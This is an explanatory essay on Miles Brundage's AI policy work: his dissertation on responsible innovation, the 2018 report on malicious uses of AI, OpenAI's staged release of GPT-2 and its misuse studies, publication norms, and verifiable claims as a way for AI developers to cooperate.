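# Miles Brundage's AI Policy Research, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to OpenAI

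## Responsible innovation and AI as a general-purpose technology

Miles Brundage researches AI policy, or how governments, companies and scientists should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. He led policy research at OpenAI, and after leaving in October 2024 he founded an institute that works on independent audits of AI developers. Several of his later views, especially on what developers should publish and how rivals can cooperate, have roots in his doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University.

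Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, an essay of October 2024, gave a short account of his posts:

- US Department of Energy: a brief spell in government.
- Arizona State University: a PhD in Human and Social Dimensions of Science and Technology.
- University of Oxford: a postdoctoral research post.
- OpenAI, for more than six years: research scientist on the Policy team, then Head of Policy Research, then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks).

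A February 2017 ASU News profile, *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence, responsible innovation through collaboration*, described Brundage as already a research fellow at Oxford while he finished his PhD. He had become interested in AI about five years earlier, while working on energy policy in Washington. At Arizona State, he first studied solar power and biofuels.

At Oxford, Brundage worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a multidisciplinary group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), AI became a main subject there almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival, and the chapter on AI outgrew it. In its closing statement, FHI blamed its closure in April 2024 on friction with Oxford's Faculty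 of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020. The same statement lists FHI's key papers on AI governance, including a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, with Brundage as lead author, and a research agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe.

Dafoe ran the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside FHI and later became independent. GovAI's 2024 annual report described work on several topics, including safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. A third organisation in the same circle is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University in Washington.

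Brundage's ties to GovAI and CSET appear in acknowledgements and author lists. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) thanks Brundage and Helen Toner, who later joined CSET, for comments and related work. In his dissertation, Brundage thanks Dafoe and Carrick Flynn as FHI colleagues. Dafoe, Flynn and Toner were also among his co-authors on the malicious use report, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI wrote later papers with him. These ties don't show that he was employed by either organization, and his own list of posts includes neither.

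### The dissertation and its verdict on AI governance

In his dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brundage set out to connect AI to an existing school of science policy. His committee approved it in April 2018, but he added later events to the final version, dated December 2019, above all OpenAI's release that year of GPT-2, a system that generates text. He took part in that release, as he says in a footnote, so GPT-2 is a useful illustration of his framework but a poor independent test of it.

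Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a school of thought that asks researchers to foresee the social effects of their work, question their assumptions, include those affected and change course in response. Its precursors include the ethics programme that ran alongside the Human Genome Project and technology assessment, which the US Congress pioneered through a dedicated office that budget cuts closed in the 1990s. Work on nanotechnology developed the approach further in the 2000s, when US legislation funded a centre at Arizona State to study the field's social aspects. René von Schomberg, a European Union official, then helped to establish the term and brought the approach into EU research funding. Brundage takes his version from Jack Stilgoe and colleagues, who in 2013 defined RRI as a kind of "collective stewardship" of science and innovation. He graded AI governance on each of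 their four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

Anticipation means exploring several plausible futures for a technology, both social and technical, rather than relying on a single forecast. Brundage found it underdeveloped in AI. There were many predictions and roadmaps, but the people who made them used unrelated methods and rarely built on one another's work. He compared AI with his old field, energy, where a US government agency gathers and analyses market data and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collects and compares expert opinion in public, and found that AI had no equivalent of either. Among the misses he listed was a 2005 collection on the next 25 years of AI. Its contributors mentioned neural networks only once, in passing, yet within about seven years these had begun to transform the field. Brundage granted that decades of careful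 scenarios had not produced adequate action on climate change, and claimed only that disciplined anticipation might be a necessary condition of good governance.

He thought reflexivity, the awareness of one's own assumptions, was too low. He relied on a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers disagreed widely about when machines would reach various milestones, yet tended to think their colleagues shared their views.

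Brundage argued that the AI community understood inclusion too narrowly. Inclusion means giving a wide range of affected people a part in decisions, but the community mostly took it to mean the gender and racial mix of its own workforce. He contrasted a NASA exercise on asteroids, for which he helped facilitate one event, with the White House's 2016 workshops on AI, two of which he attended. NASA brought together a representative sample of lay Americans, gave them carefully prepared material and asked them to consider choices the agency really faced. The White House events were mostly lectures followed by questions.

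Responsiveness, finally, means acting differently as a result of all this, and Brundage found very little of it. The Asilomar Principles, which researchers drew up at a well-publicised 2017 conference, were too abstract to guide daily work. A British set was more concrete and included the principle that robots should not deceive vulnerable users about being machines, but Hanson Robotics still presented its robot Sophia as a being with interests of its own. This is the least well supported of his four verdicts, because he had examples and interviews but no measure of what ordinary researchers did, and he calls it unclear whether their practice had changed. His 2019 additions also fit poorly with it, since OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 for months, at some sacrifice, out of concern about misuse.

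### The argument from generality

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) already existed, and so did complaints that the AI field lacked foresight. Brundage added the argument that three properties of AI make it need foresight more than most technologies do.

Brundage emphasizes AI's generality, mainly in the economists' sense of a general-purpose technology, which has uses across the whole economy, as electricity does. He distinguishes this from the ability of a single system to do many tasks without further adaptation. Even a limited skill, such as learning to label images, has uses in a vast range of settings.

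AI is also scalable. Copying a trained system costs far less than designing and training it, and a developer can send copies to billions of phones. When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model in November 2019, it was running on a public website in less than an hour.

A few organizations hold the inputs to AI research, which Brundage lists as talent, data, money, unwritten engineering know-how and computing power. He notes that groups such as Google Brain and DeepMind routinely ran experiments on hundreds or thousands of processor cores, while others had fewer than 100.

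Brundage infers from AI's generality that nobody can predict all its uses. His evidence comes from the workshop behind the malicious use report, where three dozen specialists foresaw AI-generated fake media in general but missed particular forms that soon appeared, including face-swapped "revenge porn". He then infers from this unpredictability that disciplined foresight is needed. At first sight this seems backwards, because a government that can't predict how AI will be used might do better to spend less on looking ahead and more on reacting fast.

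Brundage has two replies. The first is that anticipation differs from prediction, because one can prepare for a range of plausible futures without knowing which will arrive. The second, more substantive reply is that a few underlying capabilities support many uses. Progress in machine vision affects surveillance, medical imaging and photo sorting, so anyone who tracks it learns something about all three. Scalability and concentration raise the stakes, because mistakes spread quickly and a handful of organisations are in a position to make them.

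The second reply depends on AI having a common core, which is also the weakest point in the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology. Brundage uses the 2005 criteria of the economist Richard Lipsey and colleagues, which require a technology to have a variety of applications, room for improvement, spillovers into other activities and a fairly distinct technological core. Lipsey and colleagues found only about two dozen technologies that qualified. Brundage calls the core "perhaps the most questionable criterion" for AI, because the field uses methods as different as tree search (working through branching sequences of moves), clustering (sorting data into groups) and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward).

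In a brief defence, Brundage writes that AI in the broad sense "plausibly counts" as a general-purpose technology, and he cites economists who were more certain. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who called AI a general-purpose technology in 2017, used an older test, under which a technology must be pervasive, improvable and able to spawn complementary inventions. As Brundage reports it, that test does not require a core, so passing it does not settle the doubt. Iain Cockburn and colleagues do address the doubt, but they made the case only for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks to map almost any kind of input to almost any kind of output. Brundage then shifts to a different argument. He says that the field aims by definition at general-purpose technologies, which is not evidence that it has succeeded, and that it is already building a "cluster" of such capabilities,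 which is much less than a core.

Later events have supported the claim better than this defence did. Large neural networks now underlie the leading systems for text, images and code, so the narrow version of the claim, in which deep learning is the core technology, looks much stronger in 2026 than it did in 2018. The broad version, which covers everything called AI, still has the old problem. The narrow version is enough for most of Brundage's purposes, because it covers the systems he worries about and is the version that makes it sensible to prepare for many uses by tracking a few capabilities.

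The emphasis on generality also changed his idea of responsibility. In 2015 he proposed three questions for AI researchers: how different kinds of AI could affect society, which applications to pursue and how urgently, and what the public wants. In the dissertation he added a fourth, about how to prevent harmful uses and how developers can cooperate to publish and deploy systems responsibly.

### Trying out foresight: the 2017 scenario workshop

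Brundage tested three methods of foresight on a small scale, namely expert elicitation, scenario planning and formal modelling. He used expert elicitation, the structured collection of specialists' judgements, for the malicious use report.

Scenario planning developed at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1960s and 1970s. A group picks the uncertainties that matter most, builds a few contrasting futures around them and checks its plans against each. In June 2017 Brundage ran such an exercise in Oxford with Lauren Keeler, a member of his dissertation committee, and 11 participants. He chose them largely because they were involved in debates about AI and were nearby, and he records that the group was mostly male, white and expert.

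Participants spent much of the day looking for two dimensions that were uncertain, important and open to influence. They settled on cooperation (whether countries and companies develop AI together or against each other) and securitisation (whether governments treat AI as a security matter, with classified research and export controls). Small groups then sketched the four combinations.

| | High cooperation | Low cooperation |
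|---|---|---|
| High securitisation | "Collective Security": ransomware, or a nasty attack by a small group, pushes states together; diplomats and large technology firms matter more, universities less | No name: cyber-conflict, drone warfare, nationalisation, strong surveillance of small private projects |
| Low securitisation | "Moderate AI Progress for the Public Good": firms compete on products but share research, on the model of CERN, Europe's joint physics laboratory | "The Market for AI": investors stay important, and firms automate whatever they can collect data about |

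The grid is useful because it separates two dimensions that, Brundage says, earlier discussions had tended to conflate, as if security concerns always meant rivalry. The top left box shows that a shared fear of attack can be a reason to cooperate. He also came away from the day with a point he had not made in his earlier writing, that steps taken now can change who holds influence later. For example, treating AI as a security matter can shift power from academics to governments.

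The workshop showed little as an experiment. One of the hypotheses Brundage wrote down in advance was that participants would become less confident in their expectations, but their average confidence barely changed, from 58.75 to 58.59 on a scale from 0 to 100. A planned comparison with people who used a formal model was not possible because the surveys did not match. Choosing the dimensions took so long that nobody turned the sketches into full narratives or compared them properly. Some participants said they had come to consider a wider range of futures or to think more about China, and one participant could not say whether the day had changed their preferences.

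He also checked whether two influential policy documents, a 2016 White House report and a 2017 paper by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, had allowed for the futures in the grid by searching them for key words. Neither contained "terrorist" or its variants, and "crime" appeared only in connection with criminal justice and war crimes. This suggests a gap, though counting words is a crude way to find one, and both documents briefly discussed cybersecurity.

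Of the nine people who completed both rounds of the surveys, eight described the AI community as mostly open about its research and one as fully open. Asked how open it should be in future, two said completely open, one said mostly open, two wanted an even mixture and four said mostly closed. From this result, which he had not set out to test, Brundage hypothesizes that experts agree about the present state of the field and disagree about where it should go. Nine people from overlapping circles are not enough to establish that, but the hypothesis suited his next subject, because nobody had worked out what effects more or less openness would have.

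### A model of openness that did not work

Brundage and the software engineer David Kristoffersson built an agent-based model, a computer simulation that shows what results when many simple actors follow fixed rules. Each actor was an AI developer with a level of capability and a preference, which could represent malice or concern about safety. Brundage and Kristoffersson first treated capability as a single number, then split it into a part that developers could share, such as code and algorithms, and a part they could not, such as hardware budgets and skilled staff. In each round, developers shared or withheld their work, and new research added to the total. At the end, the program measured how unequal the developers had become.

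The first difficulty was how to model sharing. Suppose one developer has a capability of 10, another has 20, and they share everything. Adding these puts both at 30, but ignores how much they already know in common. The weaker developer may also lack the staff and machines to use what it receives. Brundage tried several rules. Under his "All" rule, every developer rises to the sum, here 30. Under "Leader", every developer rises to the best level shared, here 20. Under a third, each gains some proportion of what the others share.

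He had found no existing account of which rule was right, and the choice matters a great deal. His main measure of the outcome was the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality that runs from 0, for perfect equality, towards 1. For the pair in the example, it starts at about 0.17 and drops to 0 under both "All" and "Leader". The index therefore does not distinguish a world in which the weaker developer has doubled its capability from one in which it has tripled it, a difference that is crucial to anyone worried about a malicious developer. Brundage recognised that other measures were possible and also looked at maximum, minimum and average capabilities, but he did not settle on a best one.

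The project never reached a conclusion. The model had too many adjustable parameters, and many runs gave implausible results in which capabilities shot upwards. Some of these came from errors, such as the program adding a developer's shared work back to that developer's own total. Brundage had hoped to use the model's results in the scenario workshop but could not. He presents the failure as informative because it forced him to ask questions about openness that he had not seen anyone ask before. That is a fair point, but the method produced a list of unknowns and no guidance for a developer deciding what to release. A separate, simpler exercise, which applied game theory to cooperation between AI developers, led to published work.

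Brundage concludes that methods in the spirit of RRI have "substantial potential" for AI, though he admits that his samples were small and much of his evidence anecdotal. His more serious warning is that if only a small group adopts these tools, that group will get the benefits of better foresight, as oil companies did when they used scenario planning. The tools could then, he writes, entrench power instead of spreading the gains from AI. He therefore recommends involving far more of the public in decisions about AI and searching systematically for its most socially valuable uses.

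His own exercises did not follow that advice. He worked almost entirely with experts, reasoning that only a few thousand researchers and a few hundred policy analysts were then concentrating on AI, and he left public engagement to others. This was efficient for a doctoral student with limited time, but it meant that the people who practised foresight in his workshops came largely from the small community whose influence he wanted to see more widely shared.

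## Foreseeing misuse and deciding what to publish

In 2016 Brundage informally asked experts which of several possible AI workshops they would find worthwhile. The options included cybersecurity and international cooperation, but the experts favoured deliberate misuse, a broader topic that included cybersecurity and had little useful literature of its own. On 19 and 20 February 2017 he and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, held a workshop in Oxford on "bad actors" and AI.

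On the first day, specialists gave talks on subjects from terrorists' use of drones to the automation of cybercrime, and small groups discussed which risks were worth worrying about. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and feasible. They agreed almost unanimously on some and disagreed deeply about others. Brundage and Avin spent the next year turning the notes into a report, and sent drafts to dozens of experts. Ideas about limiting openness were the most controversial, Brundage recalls in his dissertation, but he and Avin thought the stakes justified some controversy.

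### The Malicious Use report

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set out to cover malicious use as a whole, meaning the deliberate use of AI to harm people or institutions, as distinct from accidents. The 26 authors considered only techniques that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that were plausible within five years. They sorted the threats into three domains:

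- Digital security: attacks on computer systems, such as automated hacking, or fraud that uses an imitation of someone's voice.
- Physical security: attacks on people and infrastructure, for example with swarms of small drones or by making driverless cars crash.
- Political security: surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video, which can help governments suppress dissent or damage public debate in democracies.

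The argument derives three changes in threats from six properties of AI. People can use AI for harm as readily as for good. It is efficient and scalable, so a trained system can do a job more cheaply than a person. It can exceed human ability. It lets attackers stay anonymous and psychologically distant from their victims. New methods spread fast, often within days or weeks. AI systems also have weaknesses of their own. For example, changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign can make a system misread it.

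Brundage and colleagues infer from these properties, first, that existing threats will grow. Their main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to a particular victim while posing as a friend or colleague. It works better than mass phishing, but someone has to research the victim and write a plausible message. If AI does that work, more people can attempt the fraud, attempt it more often, and target victims who were not previously worth the trouble.

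They also expect new threats. Software might steer every drone in a swarm, which no human team could do, and the AI systems that defenders install give attackers something new to exploit. Finally, they expect the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI.

The authors state that all of this holds only if defences do not keep up. Defenders can also use cheap, scalable software, as they already do with spam filters. The authors left open who would have the advantage in the long run.

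Their four recommendations were:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses.
2. AI researchers should take the harmful uses of their work seriously, let them influence research priorities and norms, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm.
3. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience, such as red teaming from computer security, a structured attempt to find flaws in a system by taking an attacker's point of view.
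4. A wider range of people and experts should join the discussion.

These recommendations are so general that they are hard to disagree with or act on. The research agenda that follows is more specific. Its ideas include assessing the risks of some papers before publication, offering a capability through a central provider that keeps the technical details private, and sharing some results only with trusted organisations. Brundage and colleagues also stressed the benefits of openness and warned developers not to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

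### How the forecasts have fared

Brundage and colleagues presented their scenarios as illustrations rather than definitive forecasts, and the five-year period they considered ended in 2023. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is therefore a better test of whether they got the direction right than of their timing.

Their forecast about hacking has held up well as a claim about what AI can do. In 2018 they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they expected it to speed up both the discovery of software flaws and the writing of code to exploit them. They also thought that hacking tools might ultimately outperform people. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the model to be far better at hacking than earlier ones. That judgement concerns what an attacker could do with such a model, not how often criminals use one.

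The workshop missed face-swapped pornography as a kind of fake media, an omission that proved significant. An EU ban on "nudification" apps began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission.

Other forecasts are too vague to score. The authors expected a "growing gap" between physical attack and defence but gave no way to measure it and no baseline for how traceable or well targeted attacks were in 2018. They expected AI to help aim propaganda at the people most susceptible to it, but did not say how far this would shift opinion. They also predicted that malicious use would rise as society used more AI. That is surely right, but it is not specific to AI, since they pointed out that criminals also took up electricity and computer networks.

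### From generality to publication norms

If the same system can help a novelist and a propagandist, the decision to publish it matters a great deal. In his dissertation, Brundage treats this as the main practical consequence of AI being a general-purpose technology. He calls for publication norms, meaning shared expectations about what AI developers release, when, to whom and after what checks.

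The first of his three arguments is that a developer cannot publish a model's good uses without also publishing its harmful ones. The same GPT-2 files that could help with poetry and programming could also produce disinformation.

Release is also practically irreversible, because anyone can copy a published model. The full GPT-2 was on one public website within an hour of its release and on a second within a day, and visitors needed no technical skill to use the model.

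Third, developers have an incentive to publish because they gain recognition, while other people suffer much of the harm from misuse. Brundage therefore expects uncoordinated publication to do harm, for example by spreading language models before anyone has worked on detecting their output or educating the public. Competition can make this worse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, under a revised safety framework, would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

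The argument is a reason to think carefully before publishing a model, but it does not establish that developers should publish less. Generality increases the good uses as well as the bad, so withholding a model also means losing large benefits. The argument is also in tension with Brundage's own view that nobody can predict all the uses of a general-purpose technology. If he is right, a committee reviewing a model before publication will miss some of the harms, which favours methods that let developers learn from real use and still change course.

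Staged release is one such method. It means publishing versions of a model in order of increasing capability, with time between them to study misuse. It differs from the alternatives in what outsiders receive and what the developer can take back:

| Method | What outsiders get | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Nothing, or a description | Nothing is out |
| Access through a company's servers | The model's answers, but not the model | Access, at any time |
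| Staged release | Weaker versions first, stronger ones later | Nothing already published, though later versions can wait |
| Open publication | The whole model, to copy and alter | Nothing |

Developers can combine these methods, but the release may not go as planned. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability AI first offered it on its own servers in 2022 and intended to publish the model later, but someone leaked the model after 12 days.

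### GPT-2 as a test case

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, in a post that Brundage co-wrote. GPT-2 is a language model, which learns to predict what comes next in a text and can therefore write. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and published them over nine months:

- February 2019: 124 million parameters
- May 2019: 355 million, together with samples of text from all four sizes
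- August 2019: 774 million
- November 2019: 1.5 billion

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained the reasoning for staged release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Larger models tend to write more coherently, so experience with a small model can inform decisions about the next. Delaying the larger models would also give researchers time to prepare defences and the public time to become more sceptical of what it reads.

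Four outside institutions studied the model under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Cornell University examined whether people believed its output, and the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the output of versions trained further on specialised text.

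At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article, chose the three or four most readable results out of 20 for each model size, and asked people to judge them. People found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the two largest versions' stories credible around 75% of the time, statistically similar to the result for real Times articles. Choosing the best results makes the model look better than its typical output would, though a propagandist could also choose the best results.

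Kreps and McCain then ran a second study without hand-picking results. Going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million, and the largest model's advantage was mainly in its best outputs. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. These results suggest that most of GPT-2's ability to deceive was already public by August, and that the final three months of delay gave people little protection.

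The detection figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's researchers tested detectors on an even mix of human and machine text, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple detector was 88% accurate on the smallest GPT-2 model's output but only 74% accurate on the largest's. When they made the models pick each word from the 40 most likely candidates, which gives less varied text, accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest and 93% for the largest. A better detector, built on the language model RoBERTa, was about 95% accurate on the largest model's output.

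Even a detector with 95% accuracy can be wrong about most of the posts it flags if few posts are machine-written. Suppose that one post in 100 on a website comes from a machine, and that the detector is right about 95% of posts of either kind. In 10,000 posts, it will correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about one flagged post in six is machine-written. Solaiman and colleagues recommended combining detection with human judgement and with data such as how fast an account posts, rather than relying on it alone.

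The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it fairly quickly began producing text that reflected the ideology. GROVER, a language model that can also detect machine-written text, missed most of this output. But it rarely labeled human writing as machine-written, so even one or two flagged posts in 100 from the same source would be grounds for suspicion.

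OpenAI also watched public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. It found talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no clear sign of large-scale misuse. The talk had died down by May. These findings are moderately reassuring about amateurs but weak evidence about governments and sophisticated criminals, who do not plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by such groups.

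### The objections

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that OpenAI gave selected news outlets a limited demonstration while it withheld the full model. Critics, many of them academics, called the company's warnings overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The Cornell results answer part of this criticism, since they showed that the model could write stories people believed. The prediction that people would misuse it was less accurate. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early talk of misuse to the media attention that followed the announcement, so the warning may have created some of the interest in misuse that OpenAI was worried about.

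A second complaint is that withholding the larger models shut out most academics. OpenAI could point to its four partners, the samples it published in May and a template agreement that other developers could use. But OpenAI chose the partners, and researchers who depend on a company for access have a reason to avoid embarrassing it. It would be fairer for a neutral board to decide who gets early access during a staged release, as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes, though someone would still have to choose the board.

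Zellers and colleagues, who developed GROVER, made a more technical argument for openness. They believed a text generator was the best detector of its own output, so publishing models would help defenders. But in OpenAI's tests, RoBERTa, which is not built to generate text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of similar size did. Defenders needed samples of the output more than they needed the model, and samples are much safer to publish.

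The most damaging objection was that outsiders could build GPT-2 themselves, and within months some did. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made a copy and planned to publish it, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it was possible. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2.

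The remaining argument for staged release is that it delays misuse by people who can use a model but could not build one. The delay has some value, because the misusers OpenAI could observe were of this kind, but it is temporary. Willison (2024) noted that anyone could by then train a GPT-2-class model for around $20. He was introducing a retrospective by Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI, co-wrote the 2018 report and is now at Anthropic. Clark compared forecasts of AI risk to financial trading, where a trader can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

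### Did norms change?

The 2018 report attracted plenty of press coverage, but Brundage writes in his dissertation that it "did not apparently influence publication norms". He thinks norms began to change faster in 2019 because GPT-2 gave people a concrete case to argue about. GROVER's developers also released their model in stages, Salesforce published an analysis of social effects alongside its own model, and Hugging Face kept some models private. These developers may have been following OpenAI or may have had the same worries independently. The report probably did have some indirect influence, since two of its authors, Brundage and Clark, helped plan or study the GPT-2 release.

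Six years later Brundage defended that release against OpenAI. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, the company wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. It said this view made it sensible to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had when it withheld GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and favoured "iterative deployment", which meant releasing systems and learning from how people use them.

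Brundage liked most of the post but objected to this history. He wrote on X, as Nolan reported in March 2025, that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, because OpenAI released the model step by step and shared what it learned. He said none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He was more worried that OpenAI seemed to be concluding that anyone with a concern needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without it the company should "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

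The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the main point. Solaiman and colleagues justified the delay by the need to study misuse and give others time to adapt, which makes sense whether AI progress is sudden or gradual. Brundage was the second author of that paper, so he is not a neutral source, but it was written more than five years before the dispute.

"100% consistent" goes too far, though. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi also defends the caution over GPT-2, arguing that nobody knew in advance what the model would do and that the worry looks silly only in hindsight. But thezvi also distinguishes open from closed deployment. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off if something goes wrong, whereas OpenAI could not recall a version of GPT-2 it had already released and could only delay the next one.

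### Release practice in 2026

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues suggested that trusted organisations might share AI tools that find software flaws but would be harmful if widely available. Anthropic took a similar approach with its Mythos models. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

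By November the two product lines shared one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI gave a few research partners early access to the larger versions of GPT-2 but eventually published every size. Anthropic instead varies what customers can do with a model according to who they are, and it can withdraw access. The old complaint about exclusion still applies, since Anthropic decides who qualifies.

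Other developers publish capable models for anyone to download, and opinion at OpenAI has shifted in that direction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an online discussion that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing model weights, the files that make up a trained model (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone there agreed and that the issue was not the top priority. The best downloadable models now come from China. American firms including Airbnb and DoorDash use them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to a congressional report that The Record covered in November 2026. The same month, Willison wrote about running one of them, Qwen 3.8, on a laptop.

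In 2018 Brundage and colleagues asked how central access could remain viable as computing power and expertise spread. In late 2026 the best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic can restrict Mythos indefinitely, but this protects the public only until another developer publishes a comparable model.

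## Verifiable claims and cooperation between AI developers

Testing an AI system carefully takes time and money, and a competitor that skips it can get to market first. A developer that can't tell whether its rivals are cutting corners has a reason to cut corners too, even if every company would prefer that they all took care. As a remedy, Brundage proposes that developers make claims about their conduct that outsiders can check.

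### Two versions of the race

Brundage took up this problem in his dissertation, when many commentators were describing an "AI arms race" between the United States and China. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues had modelled such a race in 2016 and found that, under certain assumptions, the competitors skimp on safety and all end up worse off. Brundage observed that Armstrong and his colleagues had implicitly treated the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

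He suggested that AI development might instead be a Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather share the stag, yet a hunter who doubts the other's commitment will settle for the hare.

Which game it is determines what verification can achieve. The following payoffs to one developer are invented, purely as an illustration:

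| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4 | 1 |
| Developer rushes | 3 (Stag Hunt) or 5 (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. A careful developer has an expected payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. In the Stag Hunt, a developer that rushes has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful therefore has the higher expected payoff when p is above 50%. Good enough evidence that the rival is careful makes care the better choice, so no one has to be punished for rushing.

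In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer who thinks its rival will be careful with probability p expects 2 + 3p from rushing, which is always 1 more than it expects from being careful. It therefore does better by rushing even if it is certain that the rival will be careful. Verification makes care the better choice only if rushing carries an expected penalty above 1, such as a fine or a lost contract. If inspectors catch half of those who rush, the penalty has to be above 2, and if they catch one in ten, it has to be above 10.

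Verification can also backfire in the Stag Hunt. If an inspection suggests that the rival is probably rushing, p falls below 50% and the careful developer will rush too. Accurate information helps only if enough developers are careful.

Brundage gave several reasons to think that states might be in a Stag Hunt. Many countries can use the same AI at once, and they could develop some of it jointly. A country that falls behind may still be able to defend itself. The competition also plays out over years, so a state that cuts corners can expect others to respond. Rushing alone might therefore gain a state little, but he had no measurements of the payoffs and called his analysis preliminary. Watching what developers do doesn't show which game they are in either, since they would rush both in a Prisoner's Dilemma and in a Stag Hunt where they distrusted one another.

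### From countries to companies

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applied the argument to companies. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. The paper suggests that this is most plausibly because customers, courts and regulators make it expensive to sell unsafe drugs. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm can fall on people who never bought the product, and there was little regulation aimed at AI at the time.

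The argument assumes that being first is worth a fair amount. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that this may be false, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes, and they described their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to payoffs in the Stag Hunt above, and changing any one of these can lower the level of trust at which care starts to pay:

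| Factor | Meaning | Change that lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that others will be careful | None, since this is p itself |
| Shared upside | More to gain if all are careful | 4 becomes 5 |
| Low exposure | Less to lose by being careful alone | 1 becomes 1.5 |
| Low advantage | Less to gain by rushing alone | 3 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | A worse result if all rush | 2 becomes 1.5 |

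Brundage's main contribution was four strategies: correct mistaken beliefs about how far developers' interests conflict, collaborate on shared research problems, open up more of AI development to oversight, and reward high safety standards. Companies can do all of this while competing on products.

Askell and colleagues also compared two American schemes in which an industry regulates itself. Observers generally consider the nuclear industry's inspection body more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear body may have done better because it has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose sanctions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, those sanctions provide a penalty for defecting, which inspection alone does not.

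### What makes a claim verifiable

The strategy of opening up AI development needed practical methods, and a workshop was held in April 2019 to look for them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) presented the results a year later. Its dozens of co-authors, some of whom had attended the workshop, came from AI companies, universities and policy groups such as CSET.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims" (2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose truth people can assess using evidence and arguments. Ethics principles are usually too vague to meet this standard. A promise to act in society's interests is hard to disprove, but an inspector could find that a developer had broken a promise to follow its published data protocol. More than 80 AI organisations had published principles by then, and outsiders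 had little means of telling whether the organisations followed them.

Transparency, or making information available, can help people check a claim, but a company can publish a great deal without showing whether the claim is true. An inspector can also confirm a claim using evidence that stays confidential.

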